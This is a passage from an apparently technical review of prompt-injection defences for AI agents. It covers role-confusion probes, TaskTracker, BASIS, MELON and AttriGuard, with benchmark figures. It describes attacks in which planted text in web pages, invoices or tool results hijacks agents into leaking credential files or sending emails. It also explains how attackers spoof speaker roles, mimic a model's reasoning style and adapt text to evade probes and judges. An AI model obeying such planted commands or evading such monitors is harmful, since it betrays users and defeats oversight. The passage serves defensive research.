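If the models had followed the tags, the last two columns would be close to 0% and 100%. The test is somewhat artificial, though, because a tool result seldom consists of an entire chat. In 100 attacks on gpt-oss-20b that hid a command in a web page, the command scored 51% as user text and 32.5% as tool output, so the model's representation still favoured the wrong role, but by a much smaller margin.

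Position can also mislead a model. In gpt-oss-20b, early text scored as system text whatever its tag, and a correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens into a conversation had a system score of only 5%. The researchers also tested 160 prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of system score to user score predicted which instruction the model would follow with a ROC AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. Role confusion may therefore help explain direct instruction overrides as well as planted ones.

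### From confusion to compliance

To test whether the scores predict real hijackings, Ye and colleagues gave a gpt-oss-20b agent a web page to summarise and a workspace containing a file of credentials. The page included a command to leak the file. The researchers kept the command the same but wrote 212 versions of the text around it, many of which attributed the command to a particular speaker. They measured the Userness of the command's own words before the agent responded. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent leaked the file 2% of the time when Userness was in the lowest band and 70% of the time when it was in the highest.

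Versions that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set, but all of the 5% with the highest Userness. So a bare claim about who is speaking can change how the model represents the words that follow, which would explain why a claim of authority can work without a supporting argument.

The Userness score also helped predict leaks in a regression that controlled for the speaker named in the text. With Userness measured from 0 to 1, its coefficient was 6.01, so a rise of ten percentage points multiplied the odds of a leak by about 1.8 (e^0.601) among attempts that named the same speaker.

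The paper's other attack imitates the model's own reasoning, which a model normally trusts because it supposedly reached those conclusions itself. When the researchers removed the characteristic style of that reasoning but kept the argument, the average success rate against six OpenAI models fell from 61% to 10%. The argument's quality mattered much less, since absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Ye and colleagues later reported that the leading closed models now mostly resist this attack, apparently because they have learned to distrust their own reasoning. The researchers consider that a safety problem too, because a model's reasoning is a poor guide to its behaviour if the model doesn't act on it.

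### Cause or correlation

The style experiment shows that changing the text changes the outcome, but not that the change works through the perceived role, because rewriting a passage alters many things at once. Mogford, a professional AI security tester, reproduced the main results in June 2026 on a single consumer graphics card, with somewhat different magnitudes, and then tried to settle the question by intervening inside gpt-oss-20b. Mogford compared the probe to a thermometer, which can show that someone is ill, but changing its reading doesn't cure them.

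Mogford first shifted the model's activations along the probe's reasoning direction without changing the text. Attack success hardly changed, but it also hardly changed when Mogford used a direction built specifically to alter compliance, so the method may have been too weak to show an effect. Next, Mogford replaced the internal representation of the attack text with that of the restyled version. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size reduced it just as much. Both tests used only 16 harmful requests. Mogford withdrew an initial conclusion that role confusion did not cause the attacks to succeed, and left the question open.

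One of the paper's authors replied under Mogford's post that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement and that the paper never claimed it was the cause. The causal argument relies on the agent experiment, where the command stayed fixed and only the surrounding text varied. Compliance can't have caused the Userness score, because the researchers measured the score first. A hidden common cause of both would have to change with the true tags when content is constant, respond to false claims about the speaker, and influence compliance. The author argues that anything meeting all three conditions is the perceived role, or part of it.

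This reasoning resembles the use of instrumental variables in economics and has the same weakness. It works only if the surrounding text affects compliance solely through the perceived role. Some versions of that text may have also affected compliance by resembling attacks that the model had learned to refuse, or by making the command easier to notice in a long page. The regression controls for the named speaker but not for those differences.

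Other interventions suggest that whether the role signal affects injection-following varies by model. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, describes a Microsoft defence that finds a direction in the activations associated with following injections and subtracts it from every token of every tool result. The defence uses a direction only if subtracting it makes the model follow injections less often and, where there is room for an increase, adding it makes the model follow them more often. Russinovich found that the role signal causally affected whether gpt-oss-20b followed injections, but not whether Qwen3-30B did, even though Qwen3-30B showed clear role confusion in Ye and colleagues' table. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports a similar gap in the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, where the role was readable before changes along the role direction had much effect on the model's choice of tool.

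In gpt-oss-20b, role confusion is therefore a well-supported predictor of hijacking and probably one of its causes. This evidence does not establish that role confusion explains prompt injection in general. The leak experiment used only gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues say separates the five roles unusually cleanly. They also attacked closed models but could not probe them.

### Imitating the format as well as the voice

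A model could reliably identify speakers from the boundary markers alone, because the software adds them and outside text cannot reproduce them as genuine tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that even a two-layer network could apply this rule. But in ordinary training data, the markers, formatting and style all indicate the same speaker, so a model can get the right answer from any of them. Which one it uses becomes apparent only when an attacker makes them conflict.

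Edelman and colleagues tested style and format separately by asking models whether a snippet had come from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong when only the style was misleading, but often wrong when the formatting imitated a message boundary. GPT-5.4 made more errors on misleading style. These results qualify Ye and colleagues' emphasis on style, though their own results had already shown that named speakers and position also matter.

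Attacks that combined both cues worked on every model Edelman and colleagues tested. On AgentDojo's office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the attacker's tasks when the user requested them and 29.7% when they arrived in a tool result, so the source made almost no difference. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 34.8% and 22.0%. The researchers let the attacker put any characters into a tool result, but some real tools remove or alter suspicious ones.

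Training a model to resist one cue did little to help it resist the other. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading style and another to resist imitated formatting. Each did very well on new attacks of the kind it was trained on. The copy trained on formatting gained no resistance to misleading style, and the copy trained on style reached at most 36.2% accuracy against a few kinds of imitated formatting. A developer who tested only the trained weakness could easily conclude that the model had learned to recognise where text came from.

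Other methods try to make the source of text clearer to the model. Wang and colleagues change the position numbers that a model receives with its tokens, so that the boundaries between roles stand out. Edelman and colleagues note that the published tests of this method did not include imitated formatting. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds learned gates to the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. The gates strongly improved gpt-oss-20b's recognition of tool output, as measured with Ye and colleagues' probes, and better recognition was associated with greater resistance to injection.

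### The probe as a live alarm

Ye and colleagues left open whether a mismatch between a text's true role and its measured role could flag an attack. This approach has an advantage over most detectors because the software always has a record of which text came from a tool. If part of a web page scores as user text, the monitor can raise an alarm without needing examples of similar attacks.

The original probes would probably raise many false alarms. *Heads of Security* found that gpt-oss-20b did not correctly perceive tool output even in AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, tested an adapted role probe on two newer open models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs for each. The probe's ROC AUC was 0.71 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.77 on Gemma-4-26B. These figures rose to 0.82 and 0.80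 for attacks that the models followed, so the probe responded more to successful attacks than to failed ones. But the adapted probe measured how much the planted text resembled a system message, not a user message, so it isn't a direct test of Userness.

Edelman and colleagues got much better results by training their probe on whole conversations instead of single messages and filling the messages with random tokens. The probe estimates whether the model is treating each token as tool output. It separated harmless cases from attacks almost perfectly, and at false positive rates of 1% or less it caught more attacks than the best of more than 100 configurations of probes built on Ye and colleagues' method. It also beat probes trained on examples of real injections.

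These results aren't comparable with Gupta and Tembey's, whose collection of attacks was broader and included many that failed. Edelman and colleagues tested only attacks that impersonate another speaker, and counted only those that had hijacked the model at least once in eight runs. Attackers may also adapt to the alarm. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each passage and treating a wrong answer as a sign of an attack. This was accurate until the attacks were written to anticipate the question. Gemma 4 31B then misattributed almost none of the planted passages, and Qwen3.5-27B only 25%, so this method missed most attacks. The probe still detected these attacks, but they weren't optimised against the probe, which would be a harder test.

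Some attacks may leave no useful signal where a role probe is applied. Russinovich studied attacks that keep the legitimate tool call but change one of its details, such as the recipient of an email the user asked for. The model's decision to use the attacker's value could not be detected from the planted text, only as the model wrote that value into the call. A model may also follow a planted instruction while correctly representing it as coming from a tool, and a role probe would miss that too. TaskTracker instead tests the activations for a change of task, which doesn't require the planted text to impersonate anyone.

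## TaskTracker: reading a change of task from the model's internal state

TaskTracker compares a model's internal state before and after the model reads outside text, and raises an alarm if the difference looks like the effect of a new task. Unlike a role probe, it can detect planted text that doesn't imitate anyone. Microsoft researchers and a colleague first posted it in 2024 and published it in 2025.

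In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) detect how a model reacts to instructions because they thought it too difficult to define what an instruction is, or which instructions are malicious. They therefore treat any departure from the user's task as a security failure if outside text caused it, even when the planted task is harmless. They compare this to a rule in some operating systems that lets a program write to a region of memory or run code from it, but not both.

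The reaction also depends on the model. An instruction in an unusual encoding threatens only a model that can decode it, and a filter based only on the text can't account for that difference.

### Comparing the state before and after

Each layer of the model computes numbers, called activations, for every token. TaskTracker uses only those of the last token, which can combine information from all the text before it. It records them once after the model has processed the user's task alone, and again after it has processed the task followed by the outside text. Both times, TaskTracker wraps the text in a prompt with an instruction to list the requests the model is about to carry out. The model never writes the list, because the prompt only serves to make the current task show up more strongly in the activations.

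If a(x) is the list of activations for the last token of text x at a chosen layer, the method is

Δ = a(task + document) − a(task)

P(planted task | Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · Δ + b)))

The second line is a linear probe, a logistic regression with trained weights *w* and *b*. It is like the probe Ye and colleagues fitted for roles, but it has two outcomes.

In the invoice example, the task is "summarise this month's invoices". Suppose the activations were two numbers instead of thousands, and were (0.2, 0.5) for the task alone. After the first invoice they are (0.3, 0.6), so Δ is (0.1, 0.1). After the third, which contains the planted instruction, they are (0.9, 0.1), so Δ is (0.7, −0.4). With weights of (4, −3) and b = −2, the probe gives the first invoice a probability of 0.13 and the third a probability of 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, TaskTracker would flag the third invoice before the assistant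 wrote anything.

TaskTracker subtracts the activations for the user's own request because users can ask for anything. A request for a translation and a request for a summary produce different activations, so a probe given only the final state would have to learn the full range of legitimate tasks. With the subtraction, the probe only has to learn to recognise a change from the user's request.

Abdelnabi and colleagues built a second version, in which a small neural network converts the two sets of activations into points and measures the distance between them. For Llama-3 8B, the average distance was 0.20 for clean documents and 1.30 for documents with a planted task. When they measured the distance word by word, it began to rise where the planted task started and kept rising over the words that followed, so this might help to locate the planted text.

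### Training on harmless tasks and testing on attacks

TaskTracker's training data combines existing collections. Each clean example pairs a task, usually a question, with a paragraph from Wikipedia. Its poisoned copy has an extra task at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. The training set contains 418,110 clean examples and as many poisoned ones.

The extra tasks in training were harmless, such as trivia questions and everyday writing requests. The test set used programming tasks, harmful requests and jailbreaks, introduced with different phrases. It had 31,134 examples of each kind. A probe that had only memorised the planted tasks from training would have failed on it. Adding a task makes a document longer, so a probe could also have relied on length. To guard against this, the researchers included longer, multi-paragraph documents in the test set, many of them clean.

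They trained separate probes for six open models. This is the ROC AUC at the first layer and at the best of the layers they reported:

| Model | First layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.724 | 0.998 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.738 | 0.994 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.616 | 0.996 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.829 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.668 | 0.994 |

A further test on Phi-3 3.8B checked whether the probe was just detecting questions. The poisoned documents contained a question addressed to the model, while the clean ones contained a similar question as part of the prose, along the lines of "you may be wondering". The probe separated the two poorly in early layers, with a ROC AUC of about 0.6, but the AUC was at least 0.989 from the middle of the model onwards. Activations in the deeper layers evidently reflect whether a question calls for an answer from the model.

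TaskTracker scored lower on a harder, private Microsoft collection of about 13,000 examples, which includes very long documents, several languages, code and subtler injections. Its ROC AUC was 0.934, below the 0.959 of Microsoft's text classifier, Prompt Shields, which had been trained on similar data. After retraining on such data, TaskTracker reached 0.989. A business with unusual documents would probably need to retrain it too.

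### What a ROC AUC of 0.99 leaves open

Two very different detectors can have the same ROC AUC of 0.99. One might rank 99% of attacks above every harmless document and the remaining 1% below them all, so it could catch 99% of attacks without a false alarm. Another might rank 1% of harmless documents above every attack. On 10,000 harmless documents, it would raise 100 false alarms before it caught any attacks.

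In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report TaskTracker's false positive rate at a specific threshold. They ran two versions on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron. One wrongly flagged 4.0% and the other 5.7%. At the lower rate, 10,000 emails would produce about 400 false alarms. If ten of the 10,000 contained attacks and TaskTracker caught them all, only about one alarm in 41 would be real.

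The researchers set the thresholds to keep false positives below 5% on other data, so these rates are close to their target. The rates are still far too high for a system that blocks whatever it flags, but they might be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a second, slower check.

### Harmless instructions and other limits

Office email is difficult for TaskTracker because it is full of requests from one person to another, such as "please send the report". The original study had already found this weakness in a test where Mixtral 8x7B summarised 1,000 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Although the requests in those conversations were harmless and already dealt with, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean documents and 1.57 for planted tasks.

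It fell to 0.54 when the prompt emphatically told the model to ignore any requests in the conversation. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that their method detects the instructions a model is likely to attend to. But the distances were about the same whether or not the models went on to carry out the planted task, as judged by GPT-4 from their answers. The signal therefore seems to show that a model has registered a request, but not whether it will obey.

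It is also uncertain what the activations represent. The researchers say the activations may encode the meaning of the task or something more structural, such as the point where the text switches from information to instructions.

The method assumes that each input consists of a trusted task followed by a block of data. This suits a search engine or an email summariser, but it does not cover direct injection, where the attacker writes the task. TaskTracker also has no way to treat a change of task as legitimate when the user delegates, for example by telling the assistant to do whatever the accountant's latest email asks. For longer conversations, the researchers suggest arranging each turn in the same form and running the check only when new outside data arrives.

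TaskTracker also needs access to a model's activations, which a business that rents a model normally doesn't have. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations instead. This takes relatively little compute because the second model doesn't generate any text. But it measures the second model's reaction, and the two models may differ in what they can decode or tend to follow. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) looks for drift in an agent's logged actions rather than in activations.

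### TaskTracker in an open competition

The LLMail-Inject competition tested that arrangement against human attackers. Its organisers, who included several of TaskTracker's developers, built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to write emails that would make it send a message. In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people registered and teams made 461,640 submissions. The assistant ran on either GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, and TaskTracker read the activations of open models from Microsoft's Phi family. Participants knew how each defence worked and learned after every attempt whether the defence had detected it.

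Teams that got past TaskTracker in the first phase made an average of 159 submissions before their first success. The average was 89 for Prompt Shields and 506 for an LLM judge, a language model instructed to look for injections. The number of submissions varied enormously between teams. On one task with GPT-4o-mini, in which the attacker had to extract a profit forecast from another email, 44% of the teams that tried to beat TaskTracker succeeded, compared with 60% for Prompt Shields and 32% for the judge.

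The organisers later ran every detector on the submissions that had made the assistant call its email tool:

| Detector | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase | Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields (two versions) | 60–68% | 43–49% | 0% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 14B | 76% | 90% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 MoE | 95% | 99% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
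| LLM judge | 99% | 97% | 5.0% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that text classifiers are the weakest of these defences. The last column makes the comparison less clear, because Prompt Shields missed many attacks but raised no false alarms on the Enron emails. A looser threshold might have narrowed the gap in recall. The recall and Enron figures also come from separate tests, so the two figures in a row may not reflect the same threshold.

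The recall figures probably also overstate how well TaskTracker works, because participants had aimed many of these attacks at other defences. Attackers can optimise text to evade the probes, and Zhang and colleagues cite work in which this succeeded against similar detectors.

### Probes for agents over many steps

TaskTracker's original tests used one task and one document, but an agent reads many tool results, and the injection may arrive late. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on agents doing AgentDojo's workplace tasks. Their probe reads the activations just before the agent's next reply, without subtracting an earlier state, and estimates whether the latest tool result contained an injection.

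They tested eight open models, from a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters to Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion. The ROC AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979 even when the workplaces, attacks and system messages in the test were all absent from training. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported whichever layer did best on the test data. A probe on the small model Qwen3-8B worked about as well on the other models' logs as those models' own probes did, which supports the idea of using a small open model to monitor a closed one.

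The agents often followed injections that the probe could detect in their activations, so Dong and colleagues used the probe in a defence. When it flags an injection, their software inserts a short warning about injections at the start of the agent's private reasoning and lets the agent continue. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. A false alarm does less damage than in a system that blocks, because the agent can read the warning and carry on with its work.

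### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be the injection. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) demonstrated this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* with a model that operates websites from screenshots. They added a banner containing a malicious instruction to some screenshots and trained a probe to tell these from clean ones. The probe reached a ROC AUC of 0.998.

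Li and colleagues then replaced the instruction with gibberish in the same font, colour and position. The probe separated the gibberish from clean screenshots equally well, again with a ROC AUC of 0.998, but it separated malicious banners from gibberish ones only about as well as guessing, at 0.489. The near-perfect score could therefore have come from the presence of banner text, regardless of its meaning. The probe ranked malicious banners somewhat above harmless instructions, at 0.718, so it may have picked up some meaning. The study had only 20 test runs on a single model, and Li and colleagues present it as a cautionary case.

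Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar problem on a larger scale when they repeated Dong and colleagues' training method on six open models. In AgentDojo, injections tend to arrive at predictable moments and make tool results longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, and no data from the model, reached a ROC AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

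Their more demanding test compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these clean moments. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attack, and 90% of harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

Dong and colleagues anticipated the objection and argued that shortcuts matter less with more training data, because the gap between training and test scores narrows. But that gap can only reveal shortcuts that are missing from the test set. Every AgentDojo run has a position and a length, so a probe that relies on them will do well on both sets.

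Kale and Vishwanath largely fixed the problem by adding clean moments and harmless look-alikes to the training data. These are the median shares that the probes flagged in applications they had seen in training, and in new ones:

| Case | Standard, seen | Retrained, seen | Standard, new | Retrained, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in attack formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
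| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The last row shows that, in new applications, the retrained probes raised few false alarms but missed many plainly worded attacks at the default threshold. An operator would have to reset the threshold for each application, for example by choosing one that flags 1% of its normal tool results.

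This criticism applies less to TaskTracker. Kale and Vishwanath note that its before-and-after comparison holds the conversation fixed. Its training data also paired every poisoned document with a clean copy, much like their clean moments. But it had no training examples of harmless notices written in the style of an attack, and its alarms on the Enron emails suggest that it would benefit from them.

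### Attacks that the model would resist

TaskTracker flags planted tasks whether or not the model would carry them out. A business that blocks every flagged document therefore also loses work that the model would have done correctly. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a detector meant to reject only the attacks that would succeed.

BASIS measures the model's attention to earlier text. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens. At the last token before the reply, BASIS adds up the weight that a head gives to the developer's instructions, S_ins, and to the data, S_data, and computes

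ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the instructions and 0.2 to a clean document, with the rest going to formatting markers. Its ratio is 0.75. If a planted instruction changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.5, the ratio falls to about 0.38.

Two linear probes read these ratios from all the heads. The existence probe estimates whether the data contains an injection. The breach probe, trained only on attacks, estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds, and it does so before the model starts its reply.

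The two probes rely on largely different heads. The existence score predicts poorly whether an attack will work, with a ROC AUC of 0.707 compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. This fits the earlier finding that TaskTracker's distances were about the same for planted tasks that models carried out and those they ignored.

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to classify the sentiment of texts under an instruction with no added protection. Without any defence, 322 of 500 attacks failed. Detectors that looked only for an injection rejected between 89% and 100% of those 322. BASIS rejected 12.4% of them, or about 40, and let through 8 of the 178 attacks that would have succeeded. With the two most protective instructions, the model resisted all 500 attacks unaided, so any rejection was unnecessary, and BASIS rejected at most one.

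Across six open models and four tasks, BASIS caught an average of 93.2% of the attacks that would have succeeded and rejected 18.4% of those the models would have resisted. Results varied by task, and the rejection rate for attacks the models would have resisted was 30.7% in translation. All four tasks involved processing a piece of text without tools, so the study doesn't show how well BASIS would predict an agent's actions over many steps.

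An operator of the invoice assistant could use the existence score to log the planted text and the breach score to decide whether to stop the assistant. The security team would learn about the supplier's invoice, and the user would still get the summary if the assistant was going to ignore the instruction. But at the average recall, about one successful attack in 15 would get past the breach probe, so an assistant that can send files to strangers would still need a check on the email itself.

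## MELON and AttriGuard: re-running the agent to find what caused an action

If the invoice assistant writes an email to an outside address, the email alone doesn't show whether the user wanted it or the supplier planted it. A defence can find out by running the assistant again with part of its input changed. If the assistant proposes the same email when it cannot see the user's request, the email was probably caused by something else the assistant read. This is a counterfactual test, because it compares what the assistant did with what it would have done given different input.

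In the second run, MELON hides the user's task, while AttriGuard keeps it and weakens the influence of the content the agent has read. Both work with rented models because they need no training and no access to activations. They need control of the running agent so that they can hold its next action until the second run finishes. DriftNet, from Pinjari and Saint-Germain, needs only a log, but it cannot block an action.

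### How MELON compares two runs

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action hardly depends on the user's task:

P(action | task, past actions, tool results) ≈ P(action | tool results)

In ordinary work the two probabilities differ greatly, because the task largely determines what the agent does next.

After the agent reads a tool result, MELON runs the model twice to propose the next action. The normal run uses the full session record. For the masked run, MELON deletes the agent's past actions, joins all the tool results into one text, and replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt. MELON uses this prompt to instruct the model to summarize the text and carry out any instructions in it, and provides two worked examples of how to respond. If the text contains no instructions, the model should write a summary without calling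 any tools, so a tool call in the masked run suggests that the text contains one.

MELON doesn't raise an alarm for that alone, because the agent in the normal run may be ignoring the instruction. It stores the masked run's tool calls and raises an alarm only if the normal run proposes a similar call. It keeps the stored calls for the rest of the session because the masked run, which has no other work, can start the attacker's task at once, while the normal run may do some of the user's work first.

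To compare two calls, MELON writes each as a short line of text containing the tool's name and its arguments. It reduces emails to their recipients and payments to the recipient and amount, so that differences in wording don't hide a match. An embedding model then converts each line into a list of numbers, φ, that represents its meaning. The similarity of a proposed call *c* and a stored call *h* is

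sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|)

If this exceeds 0.8, MELON stops the agent before the call takes effect.

### The invoice assistant in both runs

After the second invoice, the normal run proposes to open the third. The masked run has two ordinary invoices to summarise and calls no tools, so there is no call to match. After the third invoice, a hijacked assistant proposes an email to the outside address in the normal run. The masked run, whose prompt doesn't mention a monthly summary, follows the planted instruction and proposes an email to the same address. Both calls reduce to the same line of text, so their similarity is 1 and MELON stops the assistant. If the assistant had ignored the planted text, the normal run would have contained no email, and the user would have received the summary.

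Now suppose the invoice is genuine and the user asks the assistant to pay it. In the normal run, the assistant proposes a payment to the account printed on the invoice. In the masked run, it treats the invoice's "please pay the following account" as an instruction and proposes the same payment. MELON stops the assistant, even though the user asked for the payment.

### MELON's results

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 629 cases that pair a user's task with an attacker's. They used three models and four fixed attack templates. The attack figures below are averages over the four templates:

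| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 16.1% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 0.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | None | 15.8% | 46.5% | 57.7% |
| o3-mini | MELON | 1.0% | 36.3% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 28.5% | 54.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON | 1.3% | 46.3% | 63.9% |

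MELON ends the run when it raises an alarm, so the user's task fails along with the attack. Against the most effective attack template, it cut attack success on GPT-4o from 51% to 1%, but task completion also fell from 54% to 33%. Combining MELON with repeating the user's request after every tool result avoids part of this loss. With both, GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks under attack on average, about as many as with no defence, and attack success was 0.3%.

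The exact threshold mattered little, since any value from 0.5 to 0.9 gave an attack success rate of about 1% with the most effective template. Comparing only the tool calls mattered much more, because attack success rose to 17% when MELON compared the agent's complete responses, including its text. But ignoring the text also limits what MELON can detect. Of 66 attacks it missed, 73% involved no harmful tool call and achieved their aim through the agent's written answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

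With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 tasks, or 9.3%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in outside content, such as a bill or a to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks and not errors, because nobody had verified the instructions. They have a point, since a criminal who changes the account number on a bill may well receive the payment. But MELON raises the same alarm for a genuine bill as for a forged one, so the alarm doesn't help the user tell them apart.

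The paper also calls the defence provable. The proof concerns a version with *n* masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt, whose similarity scores MELON averages. If harmless actions have an expected similarity of μ and the threshold is θ, then

P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. A matching formula limits missed attacks. Both bounds assume that similarity is low for harmless actions and high for malicious ones. Extra runs only average out random variation. Most masked runs that follow instructions would pay the bill, so adding more of them makes that false alarm more certain. A hundred extra runs at every step would also be far too expensive for most businesses.

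### AttriGuard keeps the task and weakens the content

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes the other part of the input, the tool results that the agent has read. When the agent proposes a tool call, a second language model rewrites these results, turning code-like structures into ordinary sentences and commands into statements about what the text says. For example, "send the report" becomes "the text says that somebody should send the report". A stricter setting also weakens claims that one thing requires another.

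AttriGuard then does a shadow run, in which it gives the agent the user's task, the agent's real past actions and the rewritten results, and asks for the next action again. It reuses the real past actions because two independent runs would gradually diverge, and by the tenth step a difference between them might have nothing to do with an attack.

AttriGuard allows a proposed call if the shadow run contains the same call with the same arguments, and blocks it if the shadow run never uses that tool. If the shadow run uses the tool with different arguments, a language model compares the proposed call with the user's task and the shadow run's version to check whether the proposed call fits the task. After a block, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, then continues working.

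In the invoice example, the shadow run receives a description of the text's request to send a file to an outside address. Its task is still to summarise invoices, so it probably proposes no email. AttriGuard blocks the email, and the assistant can finish the summary. If the user has asked the assistant to pay a genuine invoice, the shadow run still has that request and the account number. It proposes the same payment, which AttriGuard allows.

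The same action appearing in both runs is therefore a sign of an attack in MELON but a sign that the action is legitimate in AttriGuard. MELON relies on legitimate actions disappearing when the user's task is removed, which doesn't happen with the bill. AttriGuard relies on rewriting to remove a document's commands and keep its facts, which depends on how thorough the rewriting is. In He and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1-mini, 12% of attacks succeeded with only the mildest rewriting, compared with none at the default setting. Rewriting also loses some useful detail. An agent that worked only from the rewritten text completed 62% of harmless tasks, compared with 71% under AttriGuard, where the agent acts on the original text and the rewritten text is used only as a check.

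### What the second run costs

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four fixed attacks, and attack success was at or near zero throughout. On two of the models, they compared it with other defences. The table includes CaMeL, which plans the agent's steps before it reads any outside content:

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed with no attack | Seconds per task |
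|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 16.9% | 58% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 0.3% | 54% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 0% | 67% | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 0% | 38% | 165 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 15.5% | 60% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON | 10.5% | 54% | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | AttriGuard | 0% | 54% | 41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | CaMeL | 0% | 37% | 105 |

MELON let through 10.5% of attacks on Llama here, compared with 1.3% in its developers' own test. The attacks and set-ups differed, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for a new product. Gemini's completion rate was unexpectedly higher with AttriGuard, even though there was no attack to stop. This may be because AttriGuard adds an instruction to make independent tool calls together.

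MELON doubles the number of model calls, so it roughly doubles the bill for using a hosted model. Its two runs can happen in parallel, which limits the delay. AttriGuard has to finish rewriting before the shadow run can begin, and tasks took about three times as long with it as with no defence.

AttriGuard roughly doubled Llama's input tokens per task, from about 23,000 to 45,000, but increased Gemini's by only 7%. According to the AttriGuard paper, the attacks succeeded more often against Gemini, so blocking them early saved tokens that the agent would have spent on the attacker's work. These figures come from sessions that were under attack. Most ordinary business sessions contain no attack and offer no such savings, so a company should expect its input token use to about double.

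### When the user tells the agent to follow a document

If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker who can edit the file can add an item. The agent is then doing what the user asked when it completes that item. AttriGuard treats such cases as out of scope, along with attacks that only affect the agent's written answer. Its test excluded both kinds, which removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases.

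They do include cases in which the user delegates only part of a decision. If a user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob when it isn't, the page may legitimately determine which of them gets the email. It has no authority to add Carol, so AttriGuard should block an email to her.

When a user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document, MELON tends to block the resulting actions and AttriGuard tends to allow them. Neither can detect whether somebody has tampered with the document, so a business would need to check that separately, for example by comparing the account number on a bill with the one it paid last time.

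Tasks like these may be much more common in real work than in AgentDojo. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that most instructions in outside content are harmless and useful, such as a request to log in before checking out of a shop. They found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads. MELON's false positive rate could therefore be well above 9% for an agent that mostly handles other people's requests.

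### Random differences between runs

A language model can give different answers to the same input. AttriGuard reports that results varied even when models were set to be as predictable as possible, and suggests the main cause is that providers send requests to different machines or versions of a model. These random differences can look like attacks, so AttriGuard uses a language model to judge tool calls whose arguments differ. Requiring an exact match instead reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 71% to 65%.

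Such differences are more likely to occur in long tasks. Some of AgentDojo's travel tasks need up to 18 calls, and a 2% chance of wrongly blocking each call would give an 18-call task about a 30% chance of at least one wrongful block. AttriGuard lowered Llama's completion rate on the travel tasks by roughly 20 percentage points. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a doubtful call instead of blocking it.

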